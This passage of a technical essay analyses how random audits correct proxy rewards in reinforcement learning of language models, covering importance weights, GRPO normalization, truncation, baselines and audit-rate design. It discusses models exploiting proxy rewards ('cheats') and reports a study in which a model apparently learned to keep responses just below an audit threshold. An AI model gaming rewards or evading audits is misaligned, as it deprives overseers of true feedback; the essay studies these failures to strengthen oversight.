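Small samples can have this effect without any weights. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy over 300 responses, with two groups of correct responses that earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one of the groups became so unlikely within 1,000 updates that a batch contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 updates. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares such training to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball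 adds more balls of the same colour. The simulated policy lost only variety, because both groups were correct, but a group with a higher reward could also disappear if the batches kept missing it.

### What carries over to audits

Audits are random and don't depend on an episode's content, so at a constant audit rate a good response is as likely to be audited as a bad one, and this probability does not fall as the model changes. If only audited episodes train the model, its parameters don't change between audits, so no response can come to dominate in the meantime.

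Path dependence remains if a single audit changes the model a lot. Suppose the judge audited responses from Kim and Barke's original model, with the same learning rate and batches of 16. At q = 0.01, an audited response that starts with 11 would raise the odds of 1 over 0 as the first token by about 30%, which later audits could easily reverse. At q = 0.0001, it would raise the log-odds by about 26, so the first audited response with any reward would decide the run's outcome. Since about 5% of rewarded responses start with 11, about one run in twenty would end with half the possible reward.

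A proxy reward brings the situation closer to the original experiment, because the proxy moves the model between audits. As a cheat becomes more common, the judge audits it more often, which gives some protection, but honest answers become rare. If 1% of answers are honest and the judge audits 1% of episodes, an audited honest answer turns up once in 10,000 episodes, or once in 625 batches of 16. Penalties for cheating make other answers more likely, but they don't favour the honest answer over other wrong ones.

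Many developers train language models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can cancel the audit weight, much as Adam does. If 15 responses in a group of 16 get the same reward and the other gets a different one, the normalized reward of that other response has size 15/√16 = 3.75, however large the difference is. A weight of 1,000 then has the same effect as a weight of 100. To avoid this, developers have to apply the audit weight after the normalization.

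### Scale, rotation and variance

Kim and Barke write more broadly about enrichment, which means sampling from a helped version of the model so that more responses succeed. Many developers who use enrichment leave out the importance weights. Kim and Barke show that this effectively trains the model on a different reward, equal to the original reward multiplied by the response's probability with help divided by its probability without help. If two correct responses, each with a reward of 1, have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 without help and 0.10 and 0.02 with help, their effective rewards are 10 and 0.5.

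They split the resulting error into three parts. Let g be the true gradient, û the estimate and u its average. Then

E|û − g|² = (α − 1)²|g|² + |r|² + E|û − u|²

where αg is the part of u that lies along g, and r is the part at right angles to it. The terms are the errors of scale, rotation and variance. Correct weights remove scale and rotation errors but can greatly increase the variance.

Leaving out the audit weight changes only the size of the average update if the audit rate is constant and only audited episodes train the model. Otherwise, it generally changes the direction too.

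To isolate the effect of scale, Kim and Barke trained their small model with exact gradients and a penalty for moving away from the initial model, and multiplied the reward by up to 64. The intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell while the distorted one kept rising, so a developer who watched only the distorted objective would have missed the decline.

One experiment tested rotation with a helper that produced the half-reward responses 4.3 times as often as the model did. This gave those responses an effective reward of 2.15, against 0.46 for the best ones. Training without weights levelled off at a reward of 0.5, while training along the true gradient, with steps of the same length, reached the best responses. Neither run had any sampling noise, so the difference came only from the direction of the steps.

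### Resampling half-written responses

In a language model, the importance weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound quickly. Kim and Barke's sequential Monte Carlo correction generates N responses in parallel, one token at a time, and updates each one's weight as it goes. When the effective sample size of the weights falls below a threshold, it copies partial responses in proportion to their weights, drops others, and resets all the weights to their mean. If the mean is 1, a partial response with a weight of 3 becomes about three copies with a weight of 1, which then continue independently.

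Kim and Barke proved that this keeps the average of the plain policy gradient correct. Suppose the ratio for a single token has variance at most v and responses have l tokens. Without resampling, their bound on the variance of the average weight is ((1 + v)ˡ − 1)/N. If the program resamples whenever the effective sample size falls below τN, the bound becomes (1 + v/(τN))ˡ − 1. For v = 0.1, l = 128, N = 512 and τ = 0.8, the bound is about 390 without resampling and 0.03 with it. The bound still grows exponentially once responses are long enough relative to N. The bound for the full gradient also needs a condition on how the program orders the partial responses.

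On a constructed task with a success rate of one in 100,000, gradient estimates from ordinary weighting had 1.13 times the variance of those from the resampling method at a length of 24 tokens, and about 3,900 times the variance at 128 tokens. The test used fixed policies and did not measure the results of training.

The method helps little with audits, because an audit weight comes from one coin flip per episode and there is no growing product to interrupt.

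### A case where leaving out the weights worked

Kim and Barke also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 500 hard mathematics problems. The model initially solved about 2% of such problems on a single attempt. They compared ordinary training with two versions of enriched training, in which a copy of the model wrote answers after seeing part of a solution. One version used no weights, and the other used the sequential Monte Carlo correction. They ran each of the three methods with GRPO for 500 updates on three random seeds.

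Ordinary training was ahead until around step 250, but both enriched methods finished ahead of it on 300 held-out problems. With several attempts at each problem, the ordinarily trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained model, while the models trained with either enriched method solved more. Kim and Barke attribute this to ordinary training repeatedly reinforcing its few early successes, whereas the hints supplied successes that the model would hardly ever have found by itself.

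Corrected enrichment had a statistically significant advantage over ordinary training across several attempts, but not on a single attempt, where the 95% interval was −0.21 to +1.12 percentage points. The corrected runs were also not a pure test of an unbiased update, because GRPO's normalization breaks the exact guarantee of unbiasedness.

Leaving out the weights worked because the resulting bias was useful. With rewards of 0 and 1, unweighted enriched training amounts to imitating the successful hinted answers, which helps if those answers are good. A judge who audits suspicious episodes more often has no similar reason to want the model to learn mostly from them.

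### Truncating and dropping large weights

Developers of language models have dealt with large importance weights throughout 2025 and 2026, but these weights come from a mismatch between two policies rather than from audits. A response's weight is its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Training systems usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Many systems also keep generating responses while the model trains, so a response may come from a version several updates old.

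Weighting a response by the product of its tokens' ratios gives an unbiased gradient (Li and Liu, 2025). But if every token's ratio is 1.01, a response of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about 21,000. Most systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio, which is far more stable but ignores how the update changes the probability of the rest of the response. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that multiplies each token's ratio by those of the next few tokens. The paper's bound on the bias scales with the square of the number of tokens left out, while its bound on the noise grows exponentially with the number included.

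Two other common remedies act on the weights themselves. Truncation replaces a weight w by the smaller of w and a cap C. Masking drops a token or response whose weight falls outside a set range. (PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has a form of truncation built in, since it clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each token.)

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these remedies on three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are chosen, so these models have especially heavy-tailed weights. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

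| Treatment of the weights | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Token weights truncated at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens with extreme weights dropped | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Response weights truncated | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Responses with extreme weights dropped | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
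| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The last row is Yu and colleagues' own method, which sets a lower cap on the weights of tokens the model gives a high probability than on those of unlikely tokens. In one trained model, weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the weights, so Yu and colleagues limit only large weights.

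Accuracy depended more on which tokens the cap truncated than on how many. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the paper's cap truncated 3.8% of tokens and gave an accuracy of 34.8%. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated a similar share, 4.3%, but these were mostly unlikely tokens, and accuracy fell to 8.9%.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests token truncation together with the rejection of whole responses. Using both makes sense because one extreme token can distort an update even when the response as a whole looks normal, and many small differences can add up without any extreme token. However, in the experiments of *Beyond Precision* (2026), truncation and masking sometimes only delayed the collapse of training.

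Neither capping nor masking suits audits. Mismatch weights are mostly close to 1, so a cap affects few samples, but with a constant audit rate, every audited episode has the same large weight. A cap of 2 would cut a weight of 100 to 2, removing 98% of every correction, and masking would discard every audit.

### Learning rates that follow the effective sample size

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, adjust the learning rate when weights become uneven. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old, capping each response's weight at 8. The effective sample size of the batches collapsed first, then the model moved abruptly away from the version generating the responses and accuracy dropped sharply.

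Their remedy multiplies the learning rate by

√(ρ/ρ₀)

where ρ is the effective sample size of the batch divided by its actual size, and ρ₀ is the same ratio when the responses are fresh. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for Adam, according to which a batch four times as large allows a learning rate twice as high. Huang and colleagues calculate ρ from the original weights but still train on truncated ones, and they add a baseline designed to reduce noise.

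With responses up to ten updates old, this method scored 71.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark and took 93 GPU-hours, while training on fresh responses scored 72.0% and took 134. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the method scored 41.9%, compared with 38.4% for fresh responses. In a longer task with tool use, where responses were at most two updates old, it scored 27.8% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, compared with 26.7%, and used 40% as many GPU-hours. Training remained stable even with responses up to 128 updates old.

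They also tried simpler remedies. A fixed learning rate ten times lower prevented the collapse, but training was slower and ended at a lower accuracy. In tests on grade-school problems with responses up to 12 updates old, truncating response weights at 8 delayed the collapse longer than any other form of truncation or masking. Masking whole responses failed because it dropped nearly all of them.

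Applying the learning-rate rule to audits batch by batch would reintroduce a bias. In the earlier example, the proxy pushes by −0.5 and the correction is +1, with 16 episodes per batch and q = 0.01. If an audited episode has a weight of 100 and an unaudited one has a weight of 1, a batch without audits has an effective sample size of 16 and keeps its full learning rate. A batch with one audit has an effective sample size of 115²/10,015, or 1.3, so its learning rate falls to 29% of the normal value. The proxy keeps its full strength in batches without audits, while the corrections lose most of theirs, so the average push becomes −0.15 instead of +0.5. A developer can avoid this by setting the learning rate from the average effective sample size over many batches, so that it doesn't depend on whether the current batch contains an audit.

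Mismatch weights also tend to grow during training, unlike audit weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 updates. When the responses came from a copy of the model with reduced numerical precision, training with truncated token weights reached 43.2% accuracy, close to the 46.5% of ordinary training. When they came from the initial model throughout, the same method reached only 20.9%. Reduced precision causes a mismatch of roughly constant size, but an outdated copy falls further behind with every update, and any bias in one update increases the mismatch that the next must correct. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B, weighted training began to collapse at step 11, just as the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Refreshing the copy whenever the effective sample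 size fell that low, together with two other corrections, prevented the collapse. At a constant audit rate q, the audit weight stays at 1/q however much the model changes, so audits resemble the reduced-precision case in this respect.

### The case for abandoning the weights

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Distributed Policy Gradient*, argues that importance weights are the wrong tool even when they are exact. In his view the main problem with outdated data is failure on actions that the current model would hardly ever take. Such failures push the parameters hard but carry little useful information. He therefore multiplies each update by

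σ(advantage × surprisal)

where surprisal is minus the logarithm of the action's probability under the current model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This factor is close to 1 for a surprising success, close to 0 for a surprising failure and about one half for an expected action. It does not require knowing which policy chose the action.

Osband tested it on recognizing handwritten digits. The model guesses a digit and is trained only on whether the guess was right. The guesses come from versions of the model up to 1,000 updates old. After 10,000 updates, the error was still 90% without any correction, about 8% with exact importance weights, and 2% with Osband's factor and no weights.

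He also proves that, as the policy approaches the optimum, no weight that ignores whether an action succeeded can match this factor. The proof assumes that the weights leave the misleading samples with a fixed amount of influence. Osband applies the result to exact importance weights, but they do not satisfy that assumption. With π for the current policy, μ for the policy that chose the actions and g(a) for the gradient from action a,

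Σ μ(a) · (π(a)/μ(a)) · g(a) = Σ π(a) g(a)

so the weighted average is the true gradient. The gap in the digit test must have another cause, such as the noise in batches of 100 samples or the Adam optimizer, which weakens rare large gradients. Part of it has nothing to do with old data, since exact weights had an error of about 3% even at the shortest delays.

Dropping the weights is harder to justify for audits than for the digit test, where every sample comes with its true reward and the weight corrects only for which policy chose the action. An audit weight makes up for true rewards that nobody collected, and without it the proxy determines almost every update. Osband's factor would weaken the corrections further. If the model cheats in one episode out of a thousand and an audit gives the cheat an advantage of −1, the factor is about 0.001, which would remove about 99.9% of the correction.

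## Deep networks trained repeatedly on the same weighted examples

Audit weights can also fail when training is stable. A deep network that trains many times on the same examples and can fit all of them ends up making much the same predictions whatever their weights.

Audits are scarce, so developers have good reason to reuse them. A developer could store a few hundred audits and use them to train a reward model, a network that learns to predict the judge's verdict and can then score every later episode. With so few examples, training might take many epochs, or passes through the data.

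### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They kept the weight of one class at 1 and lowered the other's to as little as 1/256, giving 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. For each weighting, they trained networks from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs. No weight exceeded 1, so the weights could not cause the overshooting described earlier.

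Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the weights and the predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over the nine starting points, which removes some random variation.)

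The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, however, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

Switching to the Adam optimizer did not stop the weights' influence from fading, and neither did flipping 5% of the training labels, since the network could memorize the wrong labels too. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared length of the parameter vector to the loss, restored some of that influence, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. In a residual network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

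They also removed some training images from one class and lowered the weight of the other class by the same factor to compensate. The networks still favoured the class with more images. Changing the number of examples therefore had a lasting effect that the weights did not undo.

### A weight of 100 as a head start

A model with two parameters is enough to show the mechanism. Let the score of an input x be wx + b, and let the model predict "good" when the score is positive. The data consist of one good example at x = 1 with a weight of 100, and one bad example at x = −1 with a weight of 1. Let u = w + b and v = w − b, which measure how firmly the model gets the good and the bad example right. With an exponential loss, the total is

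100 e^(−u) + e^(−v)

The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), is almost equal to e^(−u) once u is large, so it leads to the same limit.

Starting from w = b = 0 and taking very small steps, gradient descent gives

u = log(1 + 200t) and v = log(1 + 2t)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The boundary between the two predictions lies where the score is zero, at x = −(u − v)/(u + v). Without the weight, it would stay at 0, halfway between the examples.

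| t | u | v | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.1 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | −0.66 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 5.3 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | 14.5 | 9.9 | −0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.1 | 14.5 | −0.14 |

At first the weight pushes the boundary almost as far as the bad example, so the model classifies nearly everything between the two examples as good. Later the boundary drifts back towards 0. Because 100 e^(−u) equals e^(−(u − log 100)), a weight of 100 has the same effect as subtracting log 100, or about 4.6, from the good example's score u. The model compensates by keeping u up to 4.6 above the bad example's score v. But it can always lower the loss further by increasing both scores, and as they grow without limit, a fixed gap of 4.6 has less and less effect on the boundary.

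In the limit, the boundary is the maximum-margin separator, which is as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. It depends only on where the examples lie.

The boundary approaches this limit extremely slowly and would not reach −0.10 until t = 500 million. With a smaller learning rate, it would follow the same path but take more steps.

The example also explains why an L2 penalty helps. Adding (λ/2)(w² + b²) to the loss stops the scores from growing forever, so the handicap stays significant. However, the boundary's position then depends on λ. With the same weight of 100, the boundary settles at −0.45 for λ = 0.1, at −0.26 for λ = 0.001 and at −0.15 for λ = 0.000001. Byrd and Lipton objected to this dependence because a developer can't use the theory of importance weighting to find the penalty that gives a weight its intended effect. Dropout doesn't limit the size of the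 parameters, which is consistent with its failure to restore the weights' influence.

### What the weights still change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that every weight lies between 1/M and M for some fixed M, and that the loss has an exponential tail, as logistic loss does. If the model can separate the data, its parameters grow without limit, and the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the gradient. A bounded weight only multiplies an example's loss by a constant, and the exponential differences between examples' losses eventually outweigh that constant.

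For linear models, they bound the distance between the direction of the parameters after t steps and the maximum-margin direction by a multiple of

(log n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M) / (γ* log t)

Here n is the number of examples, w is the list of weights, scaled to add up to 1, and γ* is the largest achievable margin. The list p* gives each example's contribution to the maximum-margin separator, and KL measures how far the weights are from these contributions. The paper states the bound for the distance, but with these constants its proof bounds the squared distance. Because of the logarithm, halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps.

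The weights still affect how quickly training approaches the limit, and training is fastest when the most heavily weighted examples are closest to the boundary. There is no reason to expect audit weights to follow that pattern, since a judge who rarely checks routine episodes gives large weights to episodes that may be easy to classify.

The weights also keep their influence when the model cannot fit every example. Xu and colleagues showed that, in the part of the space where the data conflict, a linear model then converges to a solution that depends on the weights. Suppose two identical inputs have opposite labels, with weights of 100 and 1. Logistic loss is lowest when the model gives the first label a probability of 100/101, and further training doesn't change that. The flipped labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment created no such conflict, because no two images were identical.

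Xu and colleagues proved that a neural network's margin approaches its maximum as an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, for any bounded positive example weights. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a class of very wide networks, but notes that if several networks achieve the maximum margin, the example weights may affect which one training reaches. The known theorem for deeper networks is weaker. As *ImpMIA* (2025) restates it for unweighted training, gradient descent leads to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not achieve that maximum.

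### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated Byrd and Lipton's CIFAR-10 test at small scale and again found that the weights mattered early in training. It also agreed that an L2 penalty, but not dropout, restored some of their influence.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examined the early phase of training. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They reproduced this in a simplified model with squared loss, where the time needed to learn a distinction can be calculated exactly. If common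 classes have R times as many examples, the model learns to tell them apart √R times as fast as the rare ones, and suitable weights make the speeds equal. The weighted and unweighted models end at the same point because the model can fit every label exactly, which makes the loss zero under any weights.

Experiments on large reward models show that example weights can have a big effect in a single epoch. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted 74,508 pairs of answers to reduce a Gemma 2 9B reward model's preference for long, heavily formatted text. The model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the better answer had it. Resetting the weights of 2,112 pairs (less than 3% of the data) to 1 raised accuracy on one group of safety questions from 52% to 83%.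 About 5% of the calculated weights were negative, and Wang and colleagues handled those by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, so the results don't reflect positive weights alone.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used a small trusted dataset to learn which training examples to weight more heavily. On science and coding questions, the learned weights reduced a reward model's test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Weights learned on a model with 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion. One experiment, which resembles a mixture of audits and proxy labels, combined 45,000 human judgments with 110,000 from a language model that agreed with people only 68% of the time. With equal weights, the mixture was no better than the human judgments alone, but with learned weights it gave the best result.

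These results limit the 2019 finding but don't overturn it. Both teams trained for only one epoch, and Driss and colleagues also stopped early, so the effect of the weights had little time to fade. Neither experiment tested what happens after dozens of epochs.

Developers of large reward models may have another reason to avoid repeating examples. *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, attributes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data" to the reward model memorizing its examples. The developers trained the reward model for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, followed by a stage on about 350,000 better ones. A developer with only a few hundred audits has far less data.

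Training fewer parameters is another option. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied networks in which only the last layer is retrained, so that the model usually cannot fit every example. Weights still work in this case, but the best weight isn't the inverse of the class frequency. For a rare class that makes up a share π of the data, they derived a best weight of

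(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

where δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. The formula assumes normally distributed features and squared loss, and "best" means the lowest error on whichever class does worse. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight should be 7 instead of the usual 4. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight can equalize the errors. In other words, the rare class needs more examples than half the number of features. A rare class with 50 audited examples would allow fewer than 100 features, and the last layer of a large language model usually has thousands.

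### Reusing a stock of audits

If the audit rate is constant and the reward model trains only on audited episodes, all the weights are equal, so there is no difference in weight whose effect could fade. The problem arises when audit rates differ. In the earlier example, the judge checks about 2,500 suspicious episodes, each with a weight of 2, and 50 routine ones, each with a weight of 100. As a reward model learns to fit all 2,550 verdicts, the effect of this 50-to-1 difference will gradually fade. The model may still score new routine episodes correctly, but it will have learned about them from only 50 examples. The weights make those 50 count as 5,000 in an average, but don't add the variety of 5,000 different episodes.

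A developer who plans to reuse audits should therefore spread them more evenly from the start. Discarding most of the suspicious audits would also even out the numbers, but it wastes the judge's work. Stromberg and colleagues found that well-chosen weights worked better than discarding in their setting. Otherwise, the developer can stop training early, using a separate set of audits to decide when, or keep an L2 penalty and tune it together with the weights. Larger batches and gradient clipping don't address the problem, because noise doesn't cause it.

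Stored audits that correct a proxy label behave differently, because corrections involve negative weights. Suppose that a reward model trains on proxy labels for all episodes, and that an audit finds one of these labels wrong. At q = 0.01, the true label gets a weight of 100 and the proxy label a weight of 1 − 100 = −99. If u is the score in favour of the true label, the logistic loss on this episode is

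100 log(1 + e^(−u)) − 99 log(1 + e^u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) − 99u

which falls forever as u increases. Across many fresh episodes, 99 unaudited ones with the same error would balance this push on average. But a network that memorizes individual episodes can raise the score of the audited one and still fit the wrong labels of the others. Here the weight never fades, and the score of the audited episode grows without limit.

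None of this carries over directly to fresh episodes used only once, because the model has no chance to memorize them and each new batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient at the current parameters. If the model learned to classify every fresh episode correctly, the weights might lose their effect there too, but there would be no errors left to correct.

A policy gradient differs too, because it maximizes average reward and has no loss that reaches zero on every example. Possible answers to a prompt also compete, since their probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a policy on two stored answers to the same prompt, with equal positive rewards and weights of 100 and 1. Each update simply makes each answer more likely in proportion to its weighted reward. The policy settles at probabilities of 100/101 and 1/101, so the weights keep their full effect however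 long training lasts.

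## Reducing the noise while keeping the average update correct

Developers can reduce audit noise before it reaches the optimizer by making the weighted part of the update smaller, moving audits to the episodes where they matter most, or collecting more audits before each step. These methods don't change the average gradient if they are done correctly.

### Weighting only the correction

The examples on clipping and Adam used an update in which the proxy trains the model on every episode and the audit weight applies only to the correction:

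g_proxy + (A/q)(g_audit − g_proxy)

For a given episode, A is q on average, so the expression's average over the random draw is g_proxy + (q/q)(g_audit − g_proxy) = g_audit, as with the plain estimator. The proxy cancels out, however wrong it is. Statisticians call the expression a doubly robust estimator and the proxy a control variate.

In a policy gradient, both gradients are ∇log p(τ) times a reward, so the developer can train on the reward r̃ + (A/q)(r − r̃), where r is the true reward and r̃ is the proxy reward. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this reward is unbiased and that its variance for a given episode is (1/q − 1)(r − r̃)². The proof requires a random draw that is independent of the episode and a proxy fitted only to earlier data. If the proxy had already memorized an audit's result, it would match the true reward on that episode, so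 the correction would vanish while the same error remained in unaudited episodes.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the true reward r is 1 in half of all episodes, and the proxy reward r̃ is wrong in 5% of all episodes. At q = 0.01, the weighted reward (A/q)r has a second moment of 0.5/0.01 = 50, while the weighted correction (A/q)(r − r̃) has a second moment of 0.05/0.01 = 5. But the kurtosis is about 2,000 for the correction, compared with about 200 for the weighted reward, because the correction is nonzero in only one in 2,000 episodes on average, and the weighted reward is nonzero in one in 200.

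Terms of size 100 are ten times rarer, even though the kurtosis is higher. Kurtosis rises because the fourth moment falls by a factor of 10 while the squared variance falls by a factor of 100. This matters if the developer raises the learning rate because the variance is lower. Under the rule from Suvorikova and colleagues' bounds, the rate could roughly triple, and each correction would then move the model about three times as far.

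The proxy reduces noise only if it is close to the true reward on the episodes that the model currently produces. If the proxy reward is +1 and the true reward is −1, the squared correction is 4, and randomly choosing which episodes to check adds four times as much variance as it would without the proxy. If the model learned to exploit the proxy until half of the proxy rewards were wrong, the second moment in the example would return to 50.

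### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline reduces the weighted reward itself. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, derived the best constant to subtract when training on logged recommendations. In a contextual bandit, the system sees a context, such as a user's features, takes one action and receives one reward. Let μ(a) be the probability with which the old policy chose action a, and π(a) the probability under the policy in training. The weighted gradient for one logged action is

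(∇π(a)/μ(a)) · (r − β)

Averaged over the old policy's choices, ∇π(a)/μ(a) equals Σ∇π(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline β therefore does not affect the average gradient. To minimize the variance it is enough to minimize the second moment, E[w(r − β)²] with w = |∇π(a)|²/μ(a)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

β* = E[w r] / E[w]

The best baseline is an average reward in which the samples with the largest weighted gradients count most. If the audit rate is constant, the audit weight cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the best baseline is the same as under full auditing.

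Gupta and colleagues tested the variance-minimizing baseline on simulated recommendation tasks, with a linear policy, batches of 1,024 and 32 runs per method. Training without a baseline had by far the highest gradient variance and produced the worst policies. BanditNet, an earlier method in which the developer tunes a constant by trial and error, had lower variance and produced better policies. The variance-minimizing baseline had the lowest variance and produced the best policies, and this held across several learning rates.

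They also showed that a doubly robust estimator with a constant reward prediction has the same gradient as a baseline equal to that constant. A prediction that varies by episode can remove more noise, but only if it is accurate. In all of their simulations of estimating a fixed policy's value, a constant baseline chosen to minimize the variance of that estimate had a lower error than a doubly robust estimator with a fitted reward model.

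In the running example, a baseline of 0.5 reduces the second moment of the weighted reward from 50 to 25, if ∇log p has the same length in every episode. It also reduces the largest term from 100 to 50. But once the proxy is in use, a constant baseline barely reduces the audit noise, because it cancels out of the difference r − r̃.

If developers estimate β* from the current batch and it contains only one audit, as can happen when audits are sparse, the formula returns that audit's own reward. Then r − β is zero and the audit has no effect. Estimating the baseline from earlier batches avoids this.

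### Auditing where corrections are likely to be large

The best audit rates follow from a short calculation. Let s(x) be the root-mean-square size of the correction for episodes with features x. The developer wants to minimize the second moment E[s(x)²/q(x)] while keeping the average audit rate at Q. With a Lagrange multiplier κ for that budget, the derivative for each x is −s(x)²/q(x)² + κ, which is zero when q(x) is proportional to s(x). As long as no rate exceeds 1, the solution is

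q(x) = Q s(x) / E[s(x)]

and the second moment falls from E[s²]/Q to (E[s])²/Q.

Suppose a suspicion score marks 10% of episodes, and the proxy is wrong in 41% of those and 1% of the rest, so it is wrong in 5% overall. With Q = 0.01, the best checking rates are 4.2% for suspicious episodes and 0.65% for routine ones. The table compares the methods so far.

| Weighted term | Second moment | Largest value | Nonzero once in | Kurtosis |
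|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 50 | 100 | 200 episodes | 200 |
| True reward minus 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 100 episodes | 100 |
| Correction | 5 | 100 | 2,000 episodes | 2,000 |
| Correction, best audit rates | 2.4 | 154 | 570 episodes | 5,900 |

In *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling*, Papini, Manganini and colleagues (2024) proved a matching result for choosing which episodes to generate. The sampling distribution that minimizes variance draws each episode in proportion to its probability times the length of its gradient. They could only approximate this distribution, because in general no policy produces it. A developer can set audit rates directly, but has to predict the size of a correction before doing the audit.

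If the prediction is wrong, the largest weights go to the episodes that the developer wrongly trusts. Suppose the model discovers a new cheat and uses it in 1% of episodes, and the suspicion score gives these episodes an audit rate of 0.001. Audits then find the cheat once in 100,000 episodes, and the resulting correction has a weight of 1,000. The cheat adds 0.01/0.001 = 10 to the second moment, twice as much as all the other errors add under uniform auditing. With a minimum audit rate of 0.005, audits would find the cheat once in 20,000 episodes, the weight would be 200, and the cheat would add 2 to the second moment.

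A floor at half the uniform rate guarantees that the second moment is at most twice what uniform auditing would give, however bad the predictions are. Another option is to assign half of the audit budget uniformly and half by suspicion, and to weight by the combined rate. Each episode's audit rate is then at least half what it would be if either scheme had the whole budget, so the second moment is at most twice that of the better scheme. Papini and colleagues use the same defensive idea when they take some episodes from the current policy, which keeps the importance weights bounded.

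In *Stochastic Reweighted Gradient Descent*, El Hanchi and Stephens (2021) adapt the sampling probabilities during training but keep each one above an explicit floor. Their program stores the most recent gradient length for each training example and picks the probabilities that would minimize the variance if those lengths were still accurate. Examples with large stored gradients get probabilities in proportion to them, and the rest get the floor. For strongly convex losses, they proved that the method converges at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, but with the noise at the optimum reduced to the lowest value that any sampling probabilities could achieve. With n examples, this can be up to n times lower than in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The method relies on returning to the same examples, so a developer who audits fresh episodes would need a model that predicts corrections.

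Some targeted schemes have no minimum audit rate. In Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the training program audited a response whenever one proxy reward model's score for it exceeded another's by more than a fixed threshold. It never audited responses below the threshold, and no weight can make up for that. During training, the share of responses just below the threshold was 3.7% higher than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The model may have been learning to avoid audits, although the 95% interval for the difference narrowly included zero. Changes in the model's behaviour also raised the audit rate from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

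### Sixteen audits in every step

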